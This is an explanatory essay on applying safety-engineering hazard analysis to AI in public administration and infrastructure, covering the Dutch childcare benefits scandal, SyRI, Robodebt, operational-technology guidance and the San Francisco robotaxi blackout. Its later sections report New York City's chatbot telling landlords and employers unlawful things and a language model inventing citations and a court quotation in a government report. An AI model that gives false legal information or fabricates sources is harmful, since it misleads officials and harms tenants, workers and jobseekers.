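# Finding and removing the hazards of AI in public organisations and infrastructure

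## Hazard, harm and risk in a public AI system

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could do harm before it does any. Engineers developed it for missiles, aircraft and chemical plants. Governments and infrastructure operators now run systems that depend on artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers have begun to ask whether hazard analysis works for these systems too. Much of this AI is machine learning, software that finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases. According to *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024), public bodies use machine learning to answer citizens, profile people and detect fraud, and expect it to bring cheaper services and better forecasts. In infrastructure, AI helps to run pumps, power lines and railways.

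Delfos and colleagues also object that writers on public-sector AI use the terms risk, hazard and challenge without tying them to the safety disciplines that have defined them. One survey lists both "discrimination of minorities" and "defining human values" as ethical AI risks, but discrimination is a harm, while defining values is a task. An official can't tell from a list that mixes the two which items cause which, or where to intervene. An invented example makes the terms easier to distinguish.

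### A benefits office with a fraud score

A municipal office might receive 10,000 benefit claims a year and use software that scores each claim for fraud and flags the high scores. If 2% of the claims, or 200, are fraudulent and the software catches 90% of them, it flags 180 and misses 20. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 honest claims, that adds another 490. Of the 670 flagged claims, 490, or 73%, would then come from innocent people.

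The arithmetic is correct, and the software may not be faulty. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on honest claims produces more flags than a high detection rate on fraudulent ones. In an office where 20% of claims were fraudulent, the same software would flag 1,800 guilty claimants and 400 honest ones, so only 18% of the people flagged would be innocent.

The flag's effect on a claimant depends on the office. In this one, a flag triggers a letter requesting documents. If no answer arrives within 14 days, the payment stops automatically.

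### Loss, hazard and fault

The vocabulary comes mostly from system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a matter of the whole system, and above all from Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in a system find unacceptable, whether or not anybody dies. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) advise analysts to ask each group what it values and then restate each answer as a loss. Claimants value their income, so a wrongly stopped benefit is a loss, as is a payment to a fraudster, because the treasury values public money. An accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss, such as stopping a payment to somebody who is entitled to it.

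A hazard exists before any loss occurs. Leveson defines it as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when combined with the worst conditions in the environment. In the benefits office, the hazard is that an honest claimant's payment is set to stop although nobody has established any fraud. All 490 honest claimants enter that state when the letters go out. Most of them will find their papers, answer in time and keep their money, but a claimant who is in hospital, or whose letter went to an old address, will not. The loss requires both the system's countdown to stopping the payment and a condition in the environment, such as the stay in hospital.

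Other definitions are looser. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, quotes the definition in *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's safety standard, which calls a hazard "a real or potential condition that could lead to" a mishap. Leveson objects that such wording would make flying a hazard, because an aircraft in the air could crash, and that the designers of an air traffic system could remove this hazard only by keeping planes on the ground. Her definition therefore excludes every state the system must be in to do its work. For air traffic, the hazard is two planes being closer together than the minimum separation. By the same reasoning, paying money to people who depend on it is not a hazard, even though it makes them vulnerable.

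She also leaves out whatever the designers cannot influence. People near a chemical plant may die after a leak, but whether they do depends on the wind and on where they live, which the plant's designers do not control. The designers do control the release of the chemicals, so she tells them to name the uncontrolled release as their hazard. The aim is a list of things that somebody can change. The benefits office can change what happens on the fourteenth day, even though it cannot keep its claimants out of hospital.

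This can look like dodging responsibility, since whoever draws the boundary of the system decides what counts as "environment". Leveson concedes that the boundary is arbitrary. She says engineers should also analyse the larger system, in which the local government can keep houses away from the plant and prepare an evacuation, and that each body is responsible for the part it controls. A software firm may say that it isn't responsible for the letters, but the municipality can't, because it both bought the software and writes the letters.

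*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a chain from fault to error to failure that computer engineers widely use. A fault is the supposed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the service departs from correct service. For example, a programmer may have mixed up weekly and monthly wages. This fault stays dormant until a claimant with a weekly wage applies. The record then shows a wrong income, which is an error. If the software then gives the claim a wrong score, the service has failed, but many errors never lead to a failure.

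Faults can cause hazards, but a hazard can also exist without a fault. Suppose the office ordered software that catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, and received exactly that. No component has failed, yet 490 people are still 14 days from losing their income. Engineers call a component reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system made of reliable components can still be unsafe. For that reason, Leveson's definition of a hazard does not mention failure.

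### Two hard cases

A biased dataset is a possible cause of a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas would say that calling the dataset itself the hazard is a common mistake. In their example, brake failure is a possible cause, and the hazard is a state of the whole vehicle, such as being too close to an obstacle. A dataset is a component, like a brake. Suppose that honest claimants divide evenly between the north and the south of the town, and that the software learned from years in which inspectors mostly visited the south. It now flags 2% of honest claims from the north and 8% from the south. That makes 98 and 392, the same total of 490 as before, but four fifths of the flagged claims now come from the south. The hazard is that the office puts honest people from the south on course to lose their payments far more often than their neighbours in the north.

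An office that treats the dataset as the hazard, rather than one possible cause of it, will clean the data and consider the job done, although a badly chosen threshold, or officials who check southern addresses more closely, could produce the same hazardous state. Whether a skewed dataset is itself a hazard depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A national agency whose whole task is to compile records and supply them to municipalities designs the dataset, so it can reasonably list the release of a skewed one as a hazard. The agency's hazard is then a cause of the office's hazard.

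The other case is a wrong score that nobody acts on. Suppose the office first runs a trial in which the software scores every claim, but no letters go out and no official sees the results. An honest claimant gets a high score. The absence of harm does not show that there is no hazard. Leveson and Thomas count a toxic release as a hazard even when the wind happens to carry it away from everyone, because in worse weather it would reach a town.

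During the trial, a wrong score that nobody reads is an error but not a hazard, because no event outside the office can turn it into a stopped payment. Somebody inside would have to use the score first, and the office controls its own staff and rules. Once the trial ends and a flag automatically starts the countdown to a stopped payment, the office is in a hazardous state from the moment of the flag, even in a month when every claimant answers in time. From the point of view of the firm that sells the software, the officials are part of the environment. The firm has to allow for the worst case, an official who believes every score, so it has to count a wrong score on that official's screen as a hazard.

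### The office as a system

These answers all depended on letters, rules and officials as much as on software. Researchers call the whole a sociotechnical system, which *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) defines as the technical AI components, the people who work with them and the institutions around both. In the office, this system includes the scoring model, the officials, the 14-day rule, the appeals procedure and the benefit law.

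Safety is an emergent property of such a system, meaning that it comes from how the parts interact and can't be judged from any part alone. Leveson gives the example of an automatic door. In a building, it must open whenever someone asks, because there may be a fire. On a moving train, the same door must stay shut. An engineer could not tell whether the door was safe by examining only the door, and the same is true of the scoring model. If the office used the flags to decide whom to phone and offer help with the forms, the 490 wrong flags would take some staff time and hurt hardly anyone.

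A safety constraint is a limit on what the system may do, written so that a given hazard cannot arise. Leveson and Thomas derive it by inverting the hazard: the office must not set a payment to stop until someone has established fraud. They advise against specifying a solution at this stage, since that would rule out better ones. Constraints can also conflict. The treasury will want one that forbids payments to fraudsters, but an office that waits for proof will keep paying some of them in the meantime. Similarly, train doors must open only at a platform, but must also let passengers out in an emergency between stations. The designers have to resolve such conflicts, and it is cheaper to do so early.

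Somebody must also enforce the constraint. The control structure is the layers of people, bodies and machines that direct a process, with instructions going down and feedback coming up. Here the national ministry sets rules for the municipality, the municipality instructs the head of the office, and the head instructs the officials and has the software configured. The office should report upwards how many stopped payments it later had to restore. If nobody counts these, the upper layers cannot know that the constraint is failing.

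### Diagnosing and eliminating

Diagnosing a hazard means identifying the dangerous state and tracing what could cause it. Eliminating the hazard means changing the design so that this state can no longer arise. Reducing risk achieves less than elimination. Risk combines the severity of a possible loss with its likelihood, which Leveson divides into how likely the hazard is to occur, how long people are exposed to it, and how likely it is then to lead to an accident. Rough grades such as "unlikely" and "severe" are usually enough for ranking hazards, according to *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software products that use machine learning.

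Suppose one in ten of the 490 honest claimants misses the deadline. The office then wrongly stops 49 benefits a year. A better model that flags half as many honest people would reduce that to about 25. So would a reminder that halved the share of missed deadlines, and the two together would reduce it to about 12. Both measures are worth having, but they leave the hazard in place, because the office still stops a payment when a claimant doesn't reply. If the office instead keeps paying until an official has established fraud from evidence, no one can lose their income by not answering a letter, however many people the software flags.

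Under that design, some fraudsters will collect for longer, and officials must work through 670 files. It also works only as long as the officials actually review the files. If they sign whatever the software flags, the system is back in its old state, despite the signatures. *Safety* observes that most mitigations make harm less likely but do not remove the hazard. *MIL-STD-882E* distinguishes the two by giving "Eliminated" its own level on its probability scale.

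### What sets public bodies and infrastructure apart

A shop that wrongly turns a customer away loses a sale, and the customer goes to another shop. Claimants cannot go to another benefits office, so a loss of custom does not alert the office to its mistakes. The office also cannot choose to serve only people who open their post. Among 10,000 claimants, some will be in hospital in any given fortnight, so the "worst-case environment" in the definition is routine for a public body.

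The office's decisions also carry legal force. When it stops a benefit, that decision generally stands until the office or a court reverses it. The claimant has to seek the reversal, perhaps while behind on the rent.

Failures in infrastructure can spread far. For example, a grid operator might use AI to recommend how to route power. The hazard might be a network so close to its limits that losing one line would overload the others, and the environment would be the storm that brings down the line. If the power fails, water pumps, telephone masts and traffic signals may stop too, affecting people who never dealt with the grid operator or its software.

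Delfos and colleagues add that public bodies owe the public transparency and must serve groups whose aims conflict. Conflicting aims complicate hazard analysis because, according to Leveson, the stakeholders agree on which hazards to avoid, and no set is right or wrong. An aircraft maker and an airline can usually reach such an agreement. Claimants, taxpayers and the treasury may not, and somebody then has to decide whose losses count, a decision that is more political than technical.

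Leveson also thinks that identifying hazards is usually the easy part for people who know the field, and that most mistakes come later in the analysis. Her examples are trains, aircraft and spacecraft. Dobbe, however, claims that there is no agreed method for diagnosing or eliminating the new hazards of AI in public organisations and infrastructure.

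## New hazards in public administration

Dobbe calls the hazards of AI in public organisations new. If they are instead the familiar hazards of forms and databases, offices may already have adequate methods for finding them. Governments have used software to look for benefit fraud for more than twenty years. Courts, auditors and parliaments have examined several of the results, and the Dutch evidence is the most detailed.

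### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. During the childcare benefits scandal, a directorate of the tax authority paid this benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether the parents were entitled to it. A parent who could not document a small part of the costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee of inquiry blamed ministers, officials and parliament, and also the administrative courts, which had upheld this all-or-nothing rule for years.

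The tests the government now uses to recognise victims give a fair picture of what officials did. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists five signs of bias against a parent: officials stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanded too wide a range of documents, ran a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask for missing papers, or refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. An office could do all of this with paper files, and the directorate used software at an earlier stage, to choose whose file to open.

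The directorate used a risk classification model to select applications for manual handling, according to an earlier letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023). The model learned from past applications, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of its indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Officials also added the scores to the assessments of a "screening team", according to a government brief reproduced on berthub.eu. Officials who already know a score are less able to check it independently.

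Separately, the tax authority kept a database of fraud signals, the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV). DutchNews (2021) reported that the authority used this secret list from 2013 until journalists exposed it in 2020, and that it held 270,000 names, including those of minors. The European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022) summarises the six violations for which the Dutch regulator fined the authority €3.7 million. The authority had no statutory basis for the list, kept wrong and outdated entries on it, and waited over a year before asking its own privacy supervisor about the risks. A year before that fine, the regulator had fined the authority €2.75 million for discriminatory practices in the childcare case, according to the news agency AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

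The benefits directorate supplied only a small part of those names. *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), a study by the accountancy firm PwC for the tax authority, counted 9,084 people whom the directorate had registered between 2014 and 2019, and examined 450 of their files. Officials had concluded that about 64% of the 9,084 received benefit unlawfully and 13% lawfully, with the outcome unknown for the rest. "Unlawfully" meant that the person had no right to the benefit or had received the wrong amount, regardless of intent, so the 64% is not a fraud rate.

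PwC also found that an employee picked the signals for this database by hand. This is hard to reconcile with the common account, repeated in NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024), that an algorithm caused the scandal. The risk model helped choose whom officials checked, but the all-or-nothing rule, the blacklist and the refusal to look at individual cases were human policies that would have ruined some families however those families had been selected.

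### Counting the victims

Dobbe (2022) put the number of wrongly accused families at more than 26,000. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Recognised parents get at least €30,000, and the average award is €40,418. For material damage, the government pays a quarter of the amount by which it disadvantaged the parent. For distress, it pays €500 for each half-year the trouble lasted.

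The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion of the €11.6 billion set aside by the end of 2025, according to the government's answers in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Only about €1.7 billion of this went on the awards just described. The rest went on items such as settling debts, support from municipalities and running the scheme. Parents who lost more, for example a house or a job, can claim further damages. About 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and 3,300 of them had received compensation, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026).

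The government wants to finish the financial redress by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the foundation that handles many of the claims was closing about 300 a month and needed to close at least 675, according to ANP's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*. ANP's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that by October the government was expected to miss its deadline.

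Whether all the compensated parents were victims is also disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC, drawing on seven sources and internal documents, found that at least 20,000 of them were not. If so, the number of victims would be nearer 24,000 than 44,000. The responsible state secretary, Sandra Palmen, calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete.

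Part of the quarrel is over some parents whom the government recognised as victims because it couldn't show that anyone had written to them before their benefit went to zero. Records of outgoing post exist, but Palmen argues that they prove only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how the parent replied. Settling the matter would require a new assessment of every parent, which Palmen refuses to order. The assessments have also erred in the other direction. A quick first test failed to recognise 14,805 parents, about a third of all recognised victims, but the full assessment later accepted them. Any single figure for the scandal therefore depends on an error-prone procedure.

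### Three mechanisms

*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) applies STPA, a method that looks for unsafe decisions even where no part has failed, to the tax authority's processes. It identifies three mechanisms by which they produced such harm.

One hazard was a lack of coordination. Several divisions entered and updated signals in the central database, each by its own standards, and caseworkers could not find out who had registered a signal, changed it or acted on it. Suppose one division entered anonymous tips on arrival and another entered them only after checking. A caseworker used to the second division's tips would mistake an unchecked tip for a checked one, even though both divisions had followed their own rules and the database had worked as designed.

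Another hazard was a runaway feedback loop, a process that amplifies its own effects. The authority kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once someone was on the list, risk models flagged any signal about that person and forwarded it to a caseworker. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average. Until 2019, the authority also used data from the list to train and test the models.

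A model trained on the results of uneven checks can overrate the risk of people who are checked more often. Suppose officials check all 1,000 people on a list and 5% of 1,000 similar people who are not on it, and one in ten people in each group has made an error. The officials will find 100 errors in the first group and about five in the second. A model that learns from these findings and treats unchecked people as error-free will rate the people on the list as 20 times riskier, although both groups have the same error rate. It will then send more people like them to caseworkers, whose findings become the next round of training data.

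The third mechanism was a misunderstanding about a tick box. Officials ticked "1x1" for people whose cases needed further individual assessment. The debt collectors believed the tick marked verified fraud, which disqualified a person from a personal payment plan. PwC found the tick on 4,108 of the 9,084 registrations and estimated that the authority had refused about 1,000 of these people a payment plan or a debt settlement. Those refused had to repay in at most 24 monthly instalments, whatever their income, which on a debt of €30,000 is €1,250 a month.

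Enbergs and colleagues started from a scandal that investigators had already examined, and took their facts about the list and the tick box from PwC, so their analysis doesn't show that anybody would have found these mechanisms in advance. Little of the trouble lay in the model. Only the feedback loop needed machine learning, and even there the harm also required caseworkers to treat a place on the list as a reason for suspicion.

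### SyRI

A second Dutch system came before a court while its effects on individuals were still largely unknown. *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI) combined the records of public bodies, including the tax authority, municipalities and the police, to find people worth investigating for fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) uses the legislative history to reconstruct how it worked. The participating bodies and the ministry of social affairs chose a risk model together, and the bodies sent their data to an agency, the Information Bureau. The Bureau replaced names with codes, compared the records with the model's indicators and restored the names in suspicious cases. The ministry examined those cases further before risk reports went out.

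The government published a few examples of indicators. One was that a person who has several garages and has owned several vehicles has probably concealed assets. The government kept the actual models, the algorithm and the ministry's method of examination secret, arguing that fraudsters could use them to escape detection. It did not disclose them to the judges either.

Six organisations sued, and in February 2020 The Hague District Court declared the legislation unlawful because it breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But the law did not specify which objective facts could justify concluding that a person posed a higher risk, and the court could not verify the model. The law did not require the state to tell people that it had processed their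 data or filed a risk report on them. It let officials use 17 broad categories of data, which covered almost any personal information. The state had assessed the privacy risks of the law as a whole, but never those of the individual projects.

The court saw a danger that SyRI would make connections based on poverty or an immigrant background, and noted that the state had used it only in poor neighbourhoods. Nobody had to prove that a particular claimant had lost money, so the judgment is closer to finding a hazard than a loss. It is less useful as evidence about AI, because the court found no indications that SyRI actually used deep learning, data mining or risk profiles, only that the law allowed them. Dobbe, by contrast, describes SyRI as building risk profiles with statistical learning. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius stress that the ruling is specific to this one law and does not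 settle much about fraud detection in general.

### Robodebt, and whether "AI hazard" is the right category

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm using simple arithmetic. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared annual incomes in tax records with the fortnightly incomes people had reported while on benefits. If the two did not match and the person gave no explanation, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

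Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and honestly drew benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that they had concealed A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The tax record and the division are both correct, but benefit law depends on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

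People had to disprove these debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt had no lawful basis. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The royal commission on the scheme called it "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report.

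Dobbe's definition of AI covers systems built on logical rules as well as machine learning, so it may just include Robodebt. But a definition broad enough to cover Robodebt's division of income by 26 also covers most payroll software. A narrower definition is worse in practice, because an office that checked only its learning systems for hazards would have missed Robodebt. The hazard was that a person owed the government money on paper although nobody had established the debt. An averaging rule, a neural network or a careless clerk could each cause this. "Automated decision" is therefore a better category than "AI" for deciding which systems to examine, and AI matters as a source of particular causes.

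Language models have added new causes of harm. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that New York City's official chatbot for businesses was giving illegal advice. It told landlords they did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, and employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips. The chatbot could cause harm without making decisions about anyone. Its likely victims were tenants and waiters who had never used it and would not have known why a landlord or employer had treated them unlawfully.

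In 2025, Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that a report by the consultancy Deloitte cited academic works that did not exist. The Australian government had commissioned the report, for about A$440,000, on the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report also contained an invented quotation from the court judgment on Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed in October 2025 to repay part of the fee. The department maintained that the recommendations still stood, and there is no sign that any jobseeker lost money through the errors. But officials had received false information about the law on automated penalties in what looked like ordinary expert advice.

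### Are the hazards new?

The cases suggest the following argument for Dobbe's claim:

1. One model steers decisions about everybody, so a single error reaches thousands of people at once.
2. Neither the citizen nor the official can tell why the model picked somebody out.
3. The model learns from data that its own earlier results helped to produce.
4. Linked registers carry an error from one office to the next.
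5. Offices without AI did not have hazards of these kinds.
6. Therefore, AI brings new hazards to public offices.

Premises 1 to 4 each describe some real systems. The weak point is premise 5.

Government decisions can be automated at large scale without AI. Australian officials had pursued roughly 20,000 income discrepancies a year by hand. The Robodebt scheme reached about that number every week by applying one fixed rule, because an official no longer looked at each file.

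Opacity is only partly a new hazard. SyRI was opaque because the government chose to keep it secret, and publication would have fixed much of that. A learned model can stay opaque even when the office publishes all of it, because an official cannot offer a claimant thousands of numerical weights as a reason. An official's hunch is no more transparent, but a claimant can question the official, and a court can call the official as a witness.

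Governments have linked registers for decades. The United States government was matching welfare rolls against its own payroll in 1977, and the cooperation behind SyRI began in 2003. But more links do let an error spread to more registers. In 2014, both the Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, warned that the SyRI proposals hardly limited the data that officials could collect, a problem they could recognise without any theory of AI.

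The best support for premise 5 is that AI systems can learn from their own effects. Dobbe gives the example of predictive policing. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, and a model retrained on those arrests sends them back to the same streets. Police chiefs could make this mistake with a paper map, and the Dutch tax authority had a precursor of its fraud list as early as 2001, according to DutchNews. But while a paper list harms the people named on it, a model trained on that list can also raise the scores of people who merely resemble them, without anybody deciding to suspect them. Enbergs and colleagues establish that the tax authority had such a loop, though they don't estimate how many parents came under suspicion because of it.

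Their own paper nevertheless supports the sceptic, since it describes all three mechanisms as "identical to three known canonical safety problems". One could plausibly reply that the combination is new, because a loop that runs across linked registers at national scale is harder to notice than any of its parts. But the cases do not isolate the effect of the combination, and Robodebt did harm on a greater scale without a loop.

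By Leveson's definition, most of these hazards are old, because the dangerous state is the same whether or not a computer is involved. Some of the causes are new, chiefly models that extend suspicion from some people to others who have no connection to them, and language models that cite authorities that don't exist. An analyst who looks only for familiar causes can miss these, but the search also has to extend beyond AI to find problems such as the tick box.

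### What people lose

Money is the most obvious loss. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the partisan news site De Dagelijkse Standaard, describes a November 2026 ruling by a court in The Hague on a family's claim. Over eight benefit years, the tax authority had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from a mother, part of it rightly. It deducted the debts from her housing and healthcare benefits and seized her wages, leaving her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She said she lost her home twice, and the government did not contest this. The court held that the government must also compensate her three children, because it could have foreseen what the mounting debts would do to the family. The court called the case exceptional, so other children cannot simply rely on it. Dobbe mentions forced divorces and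 suicides among the effects of the scandal on other families.

Legal harm is a change for the worse in a person's rights or formal status. The "1x1" tick took away access to debt relief, and Robodebt assigned people debts they did not legally owe. People can suffer legal harm without losing money. Even if the authority never investigated someone on the fraud list, it still held their data without a statutory basis, possibly with a false suspicion attached.

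Dignitary harm means treating people as less than equal or less than honest. The SyRI court recognised it when it held that the right to private life includes protection against "discrimination, stereotyping and stigmatisation". When the state searches a poor neighbourhood for fraud, the residents suffer this harm even if all of them pass the check. The Dutch rate of €500 per half-year is more a convention than a measurement, because the harm is hard to express in money.

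People can also lose the means to contest a decision, which makes the other harms harder to undo. People could not challenge a SyRI report they did not know about, and parents could not correct entries on a secret list. Enbergs and colleagues use the term "digital cages" for the large-scale exclusion of people by administrative information systems.

The redress scheme has reproduced some of this. By the end of 2025, courts had set the Dutch redress agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them (79%). In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that decisions on parents' actual damages were completely stuck and that imposing penalties for delay had become counterproductive. A lower court refused to follow it, as Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports. The lower court set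 a penalty of €50 a day, up to €15,000, reasoning that parents would otherwise have no way left to enforce a ruling.

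## New hazards in infrastructure and from AI agents

Investigators have studied AI less thoroughly in power, water, transport and telecommunications than in benefits offices. Few accidents involving AI in infrastructure are on record, and most expert writing about the hazards is prediction. One accident, in San Francisco, left enough evidence to examine in detail. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on other computer systems, have already been involved in several incidents, some of which affected public bodies that had never deployed an agent.

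### What AI does in a plant

Engineers call the computers that run pumps, valves and switches operational technology. The main official guidance on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies, from seven countries in all. The guidance sorts the uses of AI by level, from sensors and valves at the bottom to the company's business network at the top. Predictive models, which learn from past readings, are mostly used at the lower levels, close to the machinery, while language models are mostly used in the office, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

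The table gives an invented example of a hazard for each of the four main uses, with an outside condition that could turn the hazard into a loss.

| Use | Example | Hazard | Outside condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | A grid operator predicts the evening's demand and books power stations to match | Too little generating capacity on standby | A sudden cold front |
| Maintenance | A railway predicts when bearings will wear out and replaces them shortly before | A train runs on a bearing past its safe life | A long, fast journey on a hot day |
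| Monitoring | A telephone company's model watches thousands of links for faults | A backup link is dead and nobody knows | A digger cuts the main cable |
| Control | A waterworks lets a model set the chlorine dose | Undertreated water enters the mains | Heavy rain washes sewage into the river |

These uses differ in how much time people have to catch a mistake. Staff can compare a demand forecast with yesterday's figures before they act on it, but a model that sets the chlorine dose acts before they can check its output. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise operators to limit such control unless a person is involved. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant, because these models can produce plausible but false answers.

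Monitoring has the same problem with rare events as the fraud score. Suppose a model checks 500 pumps once a day and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of the sound ones, or about five a day. If one pump a month is failing, staff will see about 150 false alarms for every real one, and they may well have stopped looking before the real one comes. The agencies list distraction from false alarms among the risks, and tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

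They illustrate their advice with a fictional company that wants a model to detect generator failures 30 days ahead. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk it writes down is replacing equipment too early. That is an odd choice, since early replacement wastes money, while a missed fault leaves a failing generator in service with staff who believe it is sound. The company does require reliable detection of failures, but anyone who copied its risk entry would leave out the more dangerous mistake.

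The agencies also recommend that every process that uses AI should be able to revert to older automation or manual operation, but they warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. If they do, the fallback gets weaker the longer the AI works well, and nobody finds out until it is needed. To maintain these skills, the agencies say staff should keep checking the model against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses.

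An operator may also acquire AI unintentionally, because some manufacturers now build it into their devices. This AI may need an internet connection to work. The agencies therefore advise operators to demand contracts that disclose such features and let the operator switch them off, though all of their advice is voluntary.

### Attackers, and failures without one

In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security divided the risks of AI in infrastructure into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of AI. A criminal might attack a water company by using a language model to break into its computers, or attack the company's AI leak detector by feeding it false readings. An example of a design failure is a detector that misses leaks because the company trained it only on data from dry summers.

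Safety engineering mainly addresses failures of design and implementation, and leaves attackers to security specialists. But all three can create the same hazard. A reservoir may run low unnoticed because a criminal falsified the readings, or because conditions have changed since the model was trained (drift). A simple float switch that sounds an alarm at low water protects against both. Separating the categories is more useful for deciding whom to call afterwards than for deciding what the plant must never be allowed to do.

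Some design failures don't belong to any single operator. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* is a 2026 project with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The researchers want to measure how fragile AI makes essential services, and they distinguish how exposed an operator is to AI, where the fragility comes from, and how mature the measures that limit the damage are. For example, two water companies might use the same model for the same pumps and be equally exposed, but if only one practised running the pumps without it, the other would be more fragile.

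Vendor concentration is one source of fragility in infrastructure. Suppose ten water companies each face a 1% chance in a given year that their forecasting software fails during a drought. If ten unrelated firms supply the software and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 100 billion billion. If one firm supplies all ten companies and a single flaw would affect them all, the chance is 1%. Each company's own risk assessment would show the same 1% in both cases, so only somebody who looks at the whole sector, such as a regulator, can see the difference.

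RAND Europe also lists the loss of staff skill and failures that spread from one system to another. The project covers energy and water in detail, with some analysis of food and telecommunications, and uses interviews, surveys, workshops and exercises in imagining future scenarios. So far it has described its framework but has not reported any findings from it. The project starts from the claim that no widely adopted approach exists for identifying and monitoring how AI affects the resilience of these services, and this supports Dobbe on infrastructure.

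### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may also ask for confirmation before crossing. A remote operator answers but doesn't steer the car. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the operator advises the car on the safest action, and the car then typically proceeds.

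The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for a response. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority puts the number of stalled cars at over 1,500. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. Cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

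At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car, so this example uses invented numbers. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 30 junctions an hour and ask for help at one junction in 100 would make 300 requests an hour. Twelve operators who need a minute for each request can answer 720 an hour, so they would be busy less than half the time.

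If the lights fail at a third of the junctions and the cars request help at one in ten of the dark ones, each moving car sends 1.2 requests an hour, one from the ten dark junctions it crosses and 0.2 from the 20 lit ones. With all 1,000 cars moving, the fleet sends 1,200 requests an hour, but the operators still answer only 720. The queue grows until 400 cars are stopped, when the 600 still moving send 720 requests an hour, as many as the operators answer. Each stopped car waits about 33 minutes.

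In this example, neither the cars nor the operators were at fault. The operators could have kept up if the cars had asked at only one in 20 dark junctions, which would have produced 700 requests an hour. Testing a single car would not reveal the threshold at which operators fall behind, because it depends on the size of the fleet, the number of staff and the share of the city without power. In system safety, this is called an emergent property.

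The situation on the real streets was worse than in the example. In an analysis, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a company that treats every car as independent. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also delayed its answers on the hotline for police and firefighters. City officials reported that one response took almost an hour.

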